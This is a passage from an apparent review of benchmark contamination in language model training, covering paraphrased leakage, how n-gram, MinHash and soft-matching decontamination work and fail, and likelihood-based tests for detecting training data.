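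Whether the experiment's duplication rate is realistic depends on the benchmark. The rate comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks are easy to duplicate by accident, whereas the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. Because every seen item had duplicates, a single benchmark took up 5% of the training set, and over ten passes the model was trained on some version of each seen item 40 times. The experiment fairly represents a benchmark as widely duplicated as MBPP, but most benchmarks are probably duplicated less.

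### Many wordings of one item

A corpus may contain several paraphrases of the same item, and research on teaching models new facts suggests that this variety makes training more effective. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on facts about companies, using zero to five paraphrases of each fact. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases and began to level off at about three.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on varied wordings of a fact with training it on one repeated statement. Repetition could teach the model to recite the fact, but training for eight times as long on the same statement did not improve accuracy on questions that required the model to apply the fact, combine it with others or reason about a counterfactual.

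This may help to explain why the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on identical copies of MATH failed when the wording changed, while models trained on altered items could often answer the originals. It also fits two results on programming. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP improved performance on unseen items more than training on verbatim copies did. Yang and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model reached 67.1% when trained on HumanEval solutions in five programming languages, compared with 48.2% when trained on solutions in C alone, although the five-language training also gave it more text to learn from.

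Spiesberger and colleagues note that developers now often create rephrased text on purpose and at scale, and they expect closed corpora to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's for that reason. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies one such method, in which a language model rewrites web pages as tutorials and other structured formats. Its contamination audit flagged any document that shared a run of ten words or tokens with a benchmark item. In the worst case, it flagged 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%, and the researchers called the contamination negligible. But the paraphrase of the ducks problem would have passed this audit, so data made by rewording needs a check that can also recognise reworded benchmark items.

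### Reinforcement learning and other later training

A score gain that appears right after contamination may not last until the model's release. Bordt and colleagues saw the advantage from verbatim copies fade with further pretraining. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) also saw it fade, but it came back when they continued through the later stages of training.

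Researchers inserted five verbatim copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets near the start of a 25-billion-token training run, using Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models of up to 4 billion parameters. By the end of the run, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. The researchers then trained both groups on the benchmarks' official training questions, which contained no planted test items. They used fine-tuning for some models and reinforcement learning for others, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Afterwards the contaminated models were ahead again, mostly by 2 to 4 percentage points. These differences are small, and the error bars do not include variation between training runs.

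After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an extra advantage only on the leaked benchmarks, but after reinforcement learning they also had a smaller advantage on uncontaminated benchmarks that test the same skills. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the leaked items were good training material and that having the same format as the evaluation prompt also helped.

Test questions can also enter during reinforcement learning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this with contamination during fine-tuning, using six mathematics and science benchmarks. For Qwen2.5 7B, adding test questions with worked answers to the fine-tuning data raised the average score from 38.4% to 47.2%. Adding test questions to a short round of reinforcement learning instead gave 39.7%, compared with 40.5% for a round without them. Llama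 3.1 8B gained about two points from the same treatment. Fine-tuning probably has a larger effect because it gives the model full solutions to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning only rewards the model's own attempts.

Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, the stage whose data contained the test items verbatim. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the increase to those items, though general practice in reasoning may account for some of it.

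Contaminated pretraining data can also make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is. Several studies had reported large gains in mathematics from reinforcement learning with little or no outside supervision. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced unreliable results of this kind to Qwen2.5, whose pretraining data probably included popular benchmarks. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, accurate rewards produced steady improvement, but random or incorrect rewards did not.

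All of this work on later training concerns test questions in their original wording. Kocyigit and Yildirim list paraphrased leakage as one case that may behave differently.

### Memorisation or learning

A model that studies a reworded question and can then answer the original has arguably learned something, which is the purpose of training. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a version of this objection, that developers may no longer need models that cope with unfamiliar tasks because they can include all common tasks in the training data. The researchers reply that anyone who takes this view should stop pretending that training and test data are separate, and that covering common tasks may still not enable a model to handle new ones.

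The MuSR results support the objection up to a point. A model that had only memorised answers would do better on the seen half than on the unseen half, and Olmo 3 did equally well on both. How far the duplicates strayed from the originals also made little difference. The quality of the solutions mattered more. Olmo 3 reached about 86–87% with solutions from Claude Opus 4.5, which gets 91.6% of the mysteries right, and about 81–83% with solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which gets 84.0%. It looks as though Olmo 3 learned a way of solving these mysteries from a better model. Training it on new mysteries from the same generator that duplicate no test item would test this directly.

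The translated test sets point the other way. Yao and colleagues made an easier version of each benchmark by replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, most of which are obviously irrelevant. The original Llama 3 model improved on MMLU from 63.8% to 90.1%. The copy trained on the French test set fell from 79.2% to 36.5%. It had apparently learned to recognise right answers without connecting them firmly to their questions. On MathQA the contaminated copies held their scores, so the same training can have different effects on different material. (Many of them were already above 90% on MathQA, which left little room to improve.)

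Rewording items at test time can also miss memorisation. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each model's accuracy on original and paraphrased items, on the premise that a model with the skill does equally well on both. But a model trained on several paraphrases could do so too.

How far a gain extends matters more to a score's validity than whether the gain counts as learning. People cite MuSR as evidence of multistep reasoning, so a gain limited to stories from one generator still makes the score misleading. The control benchmarks should show where the gain stops, but they are the weakest part of the evidence. Olmo 3 gets 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may be too hard to show a moderate improvement in reasoning. However, the contaminated Qwen3 model did improve modestly on them. ARC-Challenge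 tests science questions, and practice on logic grids probably wouldn't help much with those.

HumanEval is the best of the three controls, and its results do not fit the pattern. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, more than it raised the score on either half of MBPP. This looks like a real improvement in writing short Python functions, perhaps because the model trained on varied solutions by Claude with a comment above each line. Training on verbatim copies of MBPP lowered the HumanEval score by six points.

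Olmo 3's training data already contained ZebraLogic and MBPP items, so many "unseen" items were not new to it. Given what Kocyigit and Yildirim found, some of the gain on those items may come from old contamination that fine-tuning brought back. The MuSR runs largely avoid this problem because the researchers found no MuSR items in Olmo 3's data, and in the realistic-dose experiment each contaminated model had a clean counterpart with the same prior training.

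The evidence that reworded items can raise a score is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the resulting gain is narrow. But the equal gains on the two halves of MuSR are a practical problem for decontamination. A developer who found and excluded every duplicated item would still report 86–88% on the remaining items, compared with 66% before the model trained on the duplicates.

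## How n-gram overlap works and why rewording defeats it

Developers nearly always start with n-gram search to keep benchmark items out of their training data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) attributes this to the method's simplicity and its ability to handle huge datasets, but adds that it fails when words have been replaced with synonyms. How easily it fails depends mainly on how long a shared run has to be and how much of an item has to match, which vary between developers.

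### The search step by step

A typical search has five steps.

1. Normalise the text. The program puts everything in lower case, removes punctuation and evens out the spaces, so that differences in formatting don't hide a match.
2. Split the text into n-grams. A text of T words contains T − n + 1 overlapping runs of n words. The original ducks problem has 52 words, which gives 40 runs of 13 words or 45 runs of 8.
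3. Index the n-grams. Comparing every item with every document directly would take far too long, so the program stores the n-grams from one side in a table that it can search almost instantly.
4. Look up the n-grams from the other side in that table.
5. Apply a threshold. The developer decides how much overlap counts as contamination.

Developers usually index the benchmark, because it is small, and check the training data against it. They can also index the training data and search it for benchmark text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, indexed 46 terabytes of training data and web text, so that anyone can look up a string from any benchmark, including benchmarks released later. Building the index took 50 days on a single machine, and the index is less than half the size of the original text.

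The search for benchmark text has to happen before anything rewords the data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) introduces a training corpus that its developers machine-translated into dozens of languages. For a controlled experiment, they searched the English source documents before translating them, but they did not decontaminate the corpus they released. If an English benchmark question remains in the source documents, translation produces a reworded copy in each language, and an English n-gram search of the translations will find none of them.

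### How developers set the rule

The simplest rule flags a benchmark item if it shares a long enough run of text with the training data. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI set the threshold at 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of synthetic textbooks as training data, still uses the 13-gram rule. It applies the rule to a mixture of English and Chinese by counting each Chinese character as half a word.

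Other rules require a certain share of the n-grams to match, and then it matters whose n-grams the developer counts. For *Infini-gram* (2024), researchers used a filter that discards a document if at least 80% of the document's own 13-grams occur in the evaluation data. This removes a page made up of test material, but a long web page that quotes one question would stay in. Xu and colleagues count the item's text instead, so the length of the page makes no difference. They cut each item into 50-character substrings, starting a new one at every word, and calculate

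η = (substrings that occur in the corpus) / (all substrings of the item)

An item is "dirty" if η is at least 80%, "suspicious" if it is between 20% and 80%, and "clean" below that.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a more elaborate score. The K2-Horizon team used decon, a tool from the Olmo team, to look for shared runs of 8 tokens, the same length Meta used for Llama 3. When decon finds one, it extends the match token by token and scores the overlap. Rare phrases add more to the score than common ones, and shorter items need a closer match. The K2-Horizon team deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher.

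| Pipeline | Length of run | Overlap that triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13 words | One shared run |
| GPT-4 | 50 characters | One shared run |
| Infini-gram's filter | 13-gram | 80% of the document's runs |
| Infini-gram mini | 50 characters | 80% of the item's runs |
| K2-Horizon | 8 tokens | Weighted score of 0.85 |

How strict a search is depends partly on which n-grams it checks and how long they are. *Olmo 3* (2025) says that decon saves time by checking n-grams only at regular, non-overlapping intervals along each training document. If the interval equals n, an unbroken copy must be at least 2n − 1 tokens long to be certain to contain a whole sampled n-gram, which is 25 tokens for n = 13. The report's main description doesn't give n. Spiesberger and colleagues list it as 13, while *K2-Horizon* gives decon's default for questions as 5.

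Spiesberger and colleagues also reviewed nine model reports to see what developers disclose about their contamination checks. The n-gram lengths ranged from 10 to 20, with the longest used for Claude Opus 4.5 alongside exact and substring matching. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a check based on meaning, without naming the method. Reports on newer models tended to refer back to older reports or leave the subject out.

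Two technical reports from late 2026 are more open about the limits. The K2-Horizon team states that its search will not find paraphrased or translated items. This is a large gap, because about 10 trillion tokens of the corpus are synthetic and it includes machine-translated questions and answers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) says n-gram overlap "misses any rephrasing", so NVIDIA combines it with embedding search and a language model that judges the candidates.

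### What one changed word does

Suppose somebody copies the ducks problem and changes one word near the middle. That word is in 13 of the problem's 40 runs of 13 words, so the other 27 still match the original. The GPT-3 rule requires only one match, so it still flags the copy.

A rule that requires a large share of the substrings to match is much more fragile. The ducks problem has 43 substrings under Xu and colleagues' method. If the only copy in the corpus has "rest" where the original has "remainder", 10 of the 43 no longer match. The score falls from 100% to 77%, which changes the item's label from dirty to suspicious.

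If each word changes independently with probability p, an n-gram stays intact with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, because all n of its words must stay the same. At p = 0.2, this probability is 17% for n = 8 and 5.5% for n = 13.

These percentages make a one-hit rule look weaker than it is, because a question contains many n-grams and only one has to stay unchanged. The table also gives the chance that at least one n-gram stays unchanged in a 50-word question.

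| n | One particular n-gram, p = 0.2 | At least one in 50 words, p = 0.2 | One particular n-gram, p = 0.4 | At least one in 50 words, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 90% | 1.7% | 27% |
| 13 | 5.5% | 41% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 8% | less than 0.01% | 0.05% |

If 20% of the words are changed at random, an 8-gram search that flags any match would still find most copies, but a 13-gram search would miss more than half of them. At 40%, the 13-gram search would miss nearly all of them.

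Paraphrasing spreads changes more evenly than random substitution would, because someone who rewords a question usually changes something in every clause. This leaves fewer long stretches of unchanged words, and no n-gram survives if every unchanged stretch is shorter than n words. In the ducks problem, four well-placed changes can destroy all 40 of the 13-grams, and six can destroy all 45 of the 8-grams.

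Changing the word order breaks up runs of matching words even when every word stays. If the second sentence of the problem began "Every morning she eats three for breakfast" instead of "She eats three for breakfast every morning", it would keep all seven words, but the longest run shared with the original would be five words. Changing a sentence from active to passive also breaks up runs, because it swaps the subject and the object and changes the verb between them.

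### The ducks problem, counted

The paraphrase that Yang and colleagues printed makes all of these changes. It replaces "lay" with "produce", moves "with four" to the front of its clause as "uses four", and turns "She sells the remainder" into the passive "The remaining eggs are sold".

Of the original's 52 words, 32 also occur in the paraphrase, counting a repeated word only as many times as it appears in both texts. But their longest shared runs of words, "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", are only four words long. The longest shared string of characters is "muffins for her friends" with the spaces on either side, which is 25 characters.

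The GPT-3 rule needs a 13-word match and the GPT-4 rule needs a 50-character match, so neither flags the paraphrase, and nor does a 20-gram search. If the corpus has no other copy of the item, the method of Xu and colleagues gives an η of 0% and counts the item as clean. The K2-Horizon search needs eight matching tokens in a row. Decon needs five by default and might register a first hit, because a tokeniser can split a word such as "muffins" into two tokens, but an overlap of one short phrase would fall far below the threshold for removal.

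### Tests on reworded items

Yang and colleagues tested a 10-gram search on reworded benchmark items in 2023. They took questions from three MMLU subjects and from HumanEval, and for each test they combined 100 pairs of an item and its reworded copy with 100 random pairs. They measured success with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed pairs)

F1 is 1 if the search flags exactly the right pairs and 0 if it flags none of them. The 10-gram search scored 0 on English paraphrases and Chinese translations of the MMLU questions, in all three subjects. It also scored 0 on HumanEval solutions rewritten in Python, C or JavaScript.

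Yang and colleagues kept only rewordings that a contamination check failed to match. They also changed the format of large numbers, switched between abbreviations and full names, and altered capitals to remove leftover overlaps. The zeros therefore show that someone can reword a whole test set so that a 10-gram search finds nothing, but they don't show how often an ordinary paraphrase would escape the search.

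Spiesberger and colleagues provide better evidence on that question, because they tested the filters on duplicates that already existed in Olmo 3's data. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used an embedding search to find candidates and language models to judge which ones were semantic duplicates. They then ran reconstructions of several developers' filters, and some other standard methods, on the confirmed pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs each one removed.

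| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50-character match) | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3 (13-grams) | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3 (full pipeline) | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full pipeline) | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MinHash with 13-gram containment | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Code-clone detection | – | 0.21 |
| Code embeddings | – | 0.20 |
| All combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs, and all of them together removed 125 of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs.

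Two features of the test make the filters look worse than they would on paraphrases alone. Most of the CodeForces pairs have different problem statements and share only an algorithm, so nobody would expect a search for shared wording to find them. The Olmo team had also already decontaminated some of this data, so many of the easiest matches were probably gone.

The filters still missed pairs they might have caught. Spiesberger and colleagues classed 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs, about 176, as restating the benchmark item almost word for word. Even if all 125 removed pairs were of this kind, about 50 near-verbatim copies got past every filter.

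Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of CodeForces problems and 100% of MBPP problems among the 100 closest matches in each of five training datasets. They regard these figures as lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some real duplicates, including 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs that human annotators had labelled as "subset" matches.

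The figures could also be too high. With up to 500 candidates per problem, a single mistake by the judge is enough to give a problem a false duplicate. In a check against human labels, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, which would produce dozens of false matches per problem without further filtering. A stronger model rechecked every flagged pair, so the 75.9% figure depends heavily on how strict that second check was. The MBPP figure is easier to believe because its problems are simple and very common exercises, such as flattening a nested list or finding the volume of a sphere.

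Researchers sometimes treat a clean n-gram search as proof that a model has not memorised a benchmark. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), for example, describes a new model trained on a 630-million-row corpus after removing every row that shared a 13-gram with the benchmarks, 0.13% of the total. It concludes that a model trained without such overlap "cannot have memorized the items it is scored on". That would follow only if every copy in the corpus shared 13 words in a row with its item, and the ducks paraphrase does not. *Beyond Rephrasing* is more careful and notes that its 13-gram check does not rule out paraphrased leakage. But it also calls its counts upper bounds on leakage, which can hold only for verbatim leakage.

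### Searching for shorter runs

Reducing n to 4 would make the search match the ducks paraphrase, but it would also match every other web page that contains the phrase "at the farmers' market".

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a model that screens prompts for attacks, reports this problem in practice. The first rule compared runs of four characters and removed 92–96% of the candidate training examples. Its replacement compared runs of three words, and at some stages dropped only examples with more than 50% overlap. An overlap of 21.3% still remained with one of the test sets that the procedure was supposed to protect.

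False matches appear at longer lengths too. Yang and colleagues also ran their 10-gram search on verbatim copies, where it scored an F1 of 0.926 for abstract algebra and 0.816 for US history. If it caught all 100 copies in each subject, it must also have flagged 16 of the 100 random pairs in algebra and 45 in history. The K2-Horizon team raised decon's n from 5 to 8 so that a match would need a longer overlap, but finding paraphrases would require a lower n.

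A developer could use a small n and require a minimum share of the n-grams to match, but that share would have to be very low. Only 3 of the 49 four-word runs in the ducks problem (6%) and 7 of the 50 three-word runs (14%) recur in the paraphrase. A threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would also flag unrelated texts that contain a few of the same stock phrases.

### MinHash and longest common subsequences

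MinHash is a fast way to find documents that are nearly the same. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of different n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. MinHash gives every n-gram a pseudo-random number and keeps only the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with, say, 100 different numberings gives a good estimate from 100 numbers per text, however long the texts are.

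This comparison requires less computation but still depends on the wording. The two versions of the ducks problem share 5 of the 95 different three-word runs that occur in either, a similarity of 0.05. The usual cut-off, which Spiesberger and colleagues also used, is 0.8. Comparing single words instead, which ignores their order, raises the similarity to only 0.44.

MinHash can also miss a verbatim copy when it compares whole documents. If a 1,000-word page quotes the ducks problem exactly, most of the page's n-grams still come from other text, and the similarity is again about 0.05. The MinHash filter in Spiesberger and colleagues' table therefore also measures containment, the share of the item's n-grams that occur in the document. It removed only one of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs, far fewer than the 13-gram filter alone, presumably because a pair had to pass both tests to be removed.

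*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* describes another combination as promising: an n-gram filter with a test based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. For the ducks pair it contains 30 words, or 58% of the original, which is a much stronger signal than any n-gram count gives. But if the program calculates it only for pairs that already share an n-gram, the test can remove false matches but is never applied to the paraphrase. Calculating it for every pair would mean doing without the index that makes n-gram search practical. The test would still miss a translation, and might miss a paraphrase that reorders the clauses.

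### Soft matching

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) keeps the index but lets each search word match similar words. It represents every word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. To search for "olympics gold medal", it first lists the words close to "olympics" that occur in the corpus. It then extends each one with words close to "gold", discards the phrases that the corpus doesn't contain, and does the same for "medal". Discarding phrases early keeps the number of candidates from growing too fast. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.3 seconds.

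When two phrases have the same number of words, their similarity depends mostly on the worst-matching word. If cᵢ is the similarity of the i-th pair of words, the formula is

similarity = 1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000

"Gold medal" and "bronze medals", for instance, have word similarities of 0.63 and 0.85 and an overall similarity of 0.62. The program can also skip or insert words with a penalty, which is small for words such as "the" and larger for words that carry more information.

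Yoneda and colleagues used this to look for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks in the same corpus. They flagged a question if at least 80% of its 10-token stretches matched a phrase in the corpus with a similarity of at least 0.6. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and soft matching flagged 36 more. The researchers checked those 36 by hand and judged 29 to be real matches. In 18 of them, the corpus had nearly the same text, often with a difference as small as an extra comma. The other 11 were the same problem with different numbers. For example, a MATH question about two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11 matched a web page that used 139 and 19 and gave the solution.

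This is an improvement with a modest rate of false matches, but the method catches only lightly edited text. Under the formula, a stretch with one substitute of similarity 0.65 passes the threshold of 0.6, but a stretch with two such substitutes scores 0.58 and fails. The program also compares words one at a time and in order, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It would almost certainly miss the ducks paraphrase, which uses the passive and moves clauses. So the small number of extra matches doesn't show that heavier paraphrases are rare in the corpus.

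Soft matching also needs a lot of storage. This corpus contains 6.7 terabytes of text, and its index, which includes that text, takes up 21.6 terabytes.

### What n-gram search does well

N-gram search finds literally copied text about as well as embedding search followed by a language model judge. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik et al., 2025) checked several fine-tuning datasets against cybersecurity benchmarks. One dataset, Primus-Reasoning, was openly built from tasks in the benchmark CTIBench. N-gram search flagged about 79% of the items in one part of CTIBench and 78% in another, compared with 75% and 73% for embedding search with a judge. In two general-purpose datasets, n-gram search found nothing from any of the benchmarks, while the judge confirmed matches for 3 of the 500 questions in the CyberMetric benchmark in one dataset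 and 11 in the other.

N-gram overlap is also the only method that anyone has run over tens of terabytes of text at little cost. Xu and colleagues tested up to 1,000 items from each of 24 benchmarks. In DCLM-baseline, a widely used pretraining corpus, 27.7% of the MMLU questions and 32.6% of the ARC-Challenge questions were dirty. Another language model judge checked the matching documents and found that 82.6% of all dirty items in that corpus appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. Only about 1% were false matches, mostly very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurred in an unrelated dialogue.

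Each match points to a particular passage, so a developer can check it and delete it. The K2-Horizon team removed 88,625 documents this way and logged every deletion. About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches scored 0.95 or higher, so most were near-exact copies. This kind of search would produce that result whether or not the corpus also contained many paraphrases.

A search can catch verbatim copies only in the data the developer searches. The Olmo team used decon mainly on the later stages of pretraining, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The verbatim ZebraLogic puzzles were in the reinforcement learning data. Spiesberger and colleagues found them with embedding search, but a simple 13-gram search of that dataset against ZebraLogic would have found them too.

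## How likelihood-based tests score a text

An auditor who cannot search the training data can check whether the model predicts a benchmark item unusually well, a sign that it may have trained on the item. But models also predict some unseen texts very well, and most refinements of this test are meant to correct for that.

### Loss and perplexity

The probability P(x) of a text x is the product of its next-token probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T (the chain rule). This product shrinks with almost every extra token, which makes texts of different lengths hard to compare. Tests therefore take logarithms and average over the T tokens:

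- loss of one token: ℓₜ = −log pₜ
- average loss: L(x) = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T) / T = −log P(x) / T
- perplexity: e raised to the power L(x)

A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and less probable tokens have higher losses. A perplexity of 5 means that the average loss is the same as if the model had given every token in the text a probability of 1/5.

Suppose each word in this part of the ducks problem is one token, and a model assigns the words the following invented probabilities.

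| | She | eats | three | for | breakfast | every | morning | and | bakes | muffins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 4.61 | 3.00 |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.00000016, which gives an average loss of 1.56 and a perplexity of 4.78. If training on the problem raises the probability of "bakes" to 0.05 and of "muffins" to 0.2, and leaves the others unchanged, the average loss falls to 1.27 and the perplexity to 3.54.

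The simplest test, which Duan and colleagues label LOSS, flags every text whose average loss is below a threshold. Perplexity ranks texts in the same order as average loss, so it gives the same AUC.

### Correcting for predictable text

A model may have a low loss on a text because it trained on that text or because the text is easy to predict, like a software licence or a multiplication table. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, point out that a model can predict an unseen text well because it has learned common phrases and structures from other texts. Three older refinements compare the loss with an estimate of how hard the text is to predict.

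The reference-based score uses a second model for this estimate:

L(x; model) − L(x; reference model)

This difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two perplexities. If the reference model has an average loss of 1.60 on the ducks passage, the score is −0.04 before training and −0.33 afterwards. A passage that both models predict well scores around zero.

The reference model should have trained on the same kind of data but not on the same texts. Such a model is hard to find because developers all collect their data from the same web and their collections overlap. If the reference model also trained on the benchmark, subtracting its loss removes much of the signal. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models and found that most worked poorly, and that combining them all worked poorly too.

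The second refinement replaces the reference model with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program:

L(x) / (size of x after compression)

Repetitive text compresses well, so dividing its loss by its small compressed size raises its score and makes it look less suspicious. If two passages have the same loss, the test ranks the one that is harder to compress as more likely to be training data. Compression is quick and needs no second model, but zlib only detects repeated strings, so it cannot identify a sentence as a cliché.

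The third refinement, the neighbourhood comparison, uses altered versions of the text itself. The auditor makes n "neighbours" by replacing a few tokens with plausible substitutes, and computes

L(x) − (average loss of the n neighbours)

If this kind of text is merely easy to predict, the model should have about the same loss on the text's neighbours, which are slightly reworded copies of it. A much lower loss on the original suggests that the model trained on that exact wording. The auditor has to run the model once more for every neighbour.

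### Min-K% and Min-K%++

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the least probable tokens. Their hypothesis is that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. The score is the average log probability of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

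Min-K%(x) = (sum of log pₜ over those tokens) / (number of those tokens)

They tried values of K from 10 to 50 on a validation set and settled on 20. In the ducks passage, the lowest 20% are "bakes" and "muffins", and the score is −3.80. After the imagined training, the two lowest are "bakes" and "eats", and the score rises to −2.65. That is a change of 1.15, compared with 0.30 for the average loss. (The example flatters Min-K%, because training raised exactly the tokens that the test examines.)

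According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% tends to flag unseen texts made up of common words as training data, because they contain few improbable tokens.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Min-K%++*, tried to correct for this by comparing each token with the alternatives the model was considering at that point. The token score, as *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) writes it out, is

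(log pₜ − μₜ) / σₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over the whole vocabulary, with each possible token weighted by its own probability. The test then averages the lowest K% of these token scores.

Two tokens can both have a probability of 0.2 and still score differently. If the remaining 0.8 belongs to a single alternative, that alternative was much more probable than the actual token, which scores −2. If the 0.8 is spread evenly over 80 alternatives, the actual token was by far the most probable, and it scores +2. LOSS and Min-K% treat the two tokens identically. To distinguish them, an auditor needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position, which providers of closed models do not usually release.

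### Results on unchanged text

Duan and colleagues built the benchmark MIMIR to compare such tests fairly. They took passages of up to 200 words from seven parts of the Pile and from the Pile as a whole. They drew the trained-on passages from the Pile's training set and the unseen ones from its test set. The table gives the AUCs for the largest model, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia.

| Source of text | LOSS | Reference | Min-K% | Zlib | Neighbourhood |
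|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.517 | 0.524 | 0.520 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.660 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.514 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.512 | 0.506 | 0.497 |
| ArXiv | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.530 | 0.521 | 0.519 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.485 | 0.512 | 0.495 | 0.481 | 0.475 |
| Hacker News | 0.518 | 0.565 | 0.533 | 0.512 | 0.515 |
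| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.521 | 0.515 | 0.511 |

The only AUCs of 0.6 or more, at any model size, were on GitHub code. AUCs were slightly higher for larger models. On the full Pile, for instance, the reference-based test's AUC rose from 0.511 for the 160-million-parameter model to 0.558 for the largest.

The first of Duan and colleagues' three explanations is the large amount of training data, which leads a model to learn general patterns more than individual texts. They scored the Pythia models at successive points in training, each time on passages from the most recent 100 steps. The AUC started near 0.5, rose quickly over the first few thousand steps, and then mostly drifted down as the models saw more data.

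The second explanation is that developers train on the data only about once. In a family of models trained on web text for different numbers of passes, the AUC rose roughly in line with the number of passes. Hayes and colleagues found the same with a stronger test. For a 44-million-parameter model, one pass over a full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, while two passes over half the data, for the same total number of tokens, gave 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. However, the true positive rate at very low false positive rates did not rise in step with the AUC and sometimes fell after later passes, so more repetition did not make the test's most confident positive results more reliable.

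The third explanation is that unseen texts share many phrases with the training data. When Duan and colleagues limited the unseen passages to those that shared at most 20% of their 7-word runs with the training data, the LOSS AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666, and the Min-K% AUC on PubMed Central rose from 0.512 to 0.792. This supports the explanation, but the filter also selects passages that differ from the training data in other ways, and part of the increase comes from those differences rather than from whether the model saw the passages. Overlap also doesn't explain the differences between sources, because GitHub code has the most overlap of any source they report but is the easiest to detect.

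The filtered version has caused confusion because later papers report results from it under the same name. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) states that it uses the 7-gram version. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) probably uses the filtered version too. It lists a LOSS AUC of 0.776 on PubMed Central for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, whereas Duan and colleagues measured 0.504 on unfiltered passages. A reader who compares the two numbers directly would think the old LOSS test had greatly improved.

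### Tests that detect the date

Before MIMIR, likelihood tests had looked much more successful. Shi, Ajith and colleagues introduced Min-K% and WikiMIA, a test set of Wikipedia articles about events. Half the articles were created before 2017, and the models had probably trained on them. The other half were from 2023 onwards, too recent for any of the models to have seen. Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72, and perplexity reached 0.67.

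But the two halves also differ in age. An article about a 2023 event contains new names and topics, so an older model would predict it less well than a 2016 article even if it had trained on neither.

To test how much this matters, Duan and colleagues kept their trained-on Wikipedia passages but replaced the unseen ones with passages from articles created from August 2023 onwards. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the LOSS AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.680, Min-K% from 0.517 to 0.719 and the reference-based score from 0.579 to 0.796. Only the unseen texts had changed, so they account for the whole increase. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, and they leave open whether dates explain all of the earlier success.

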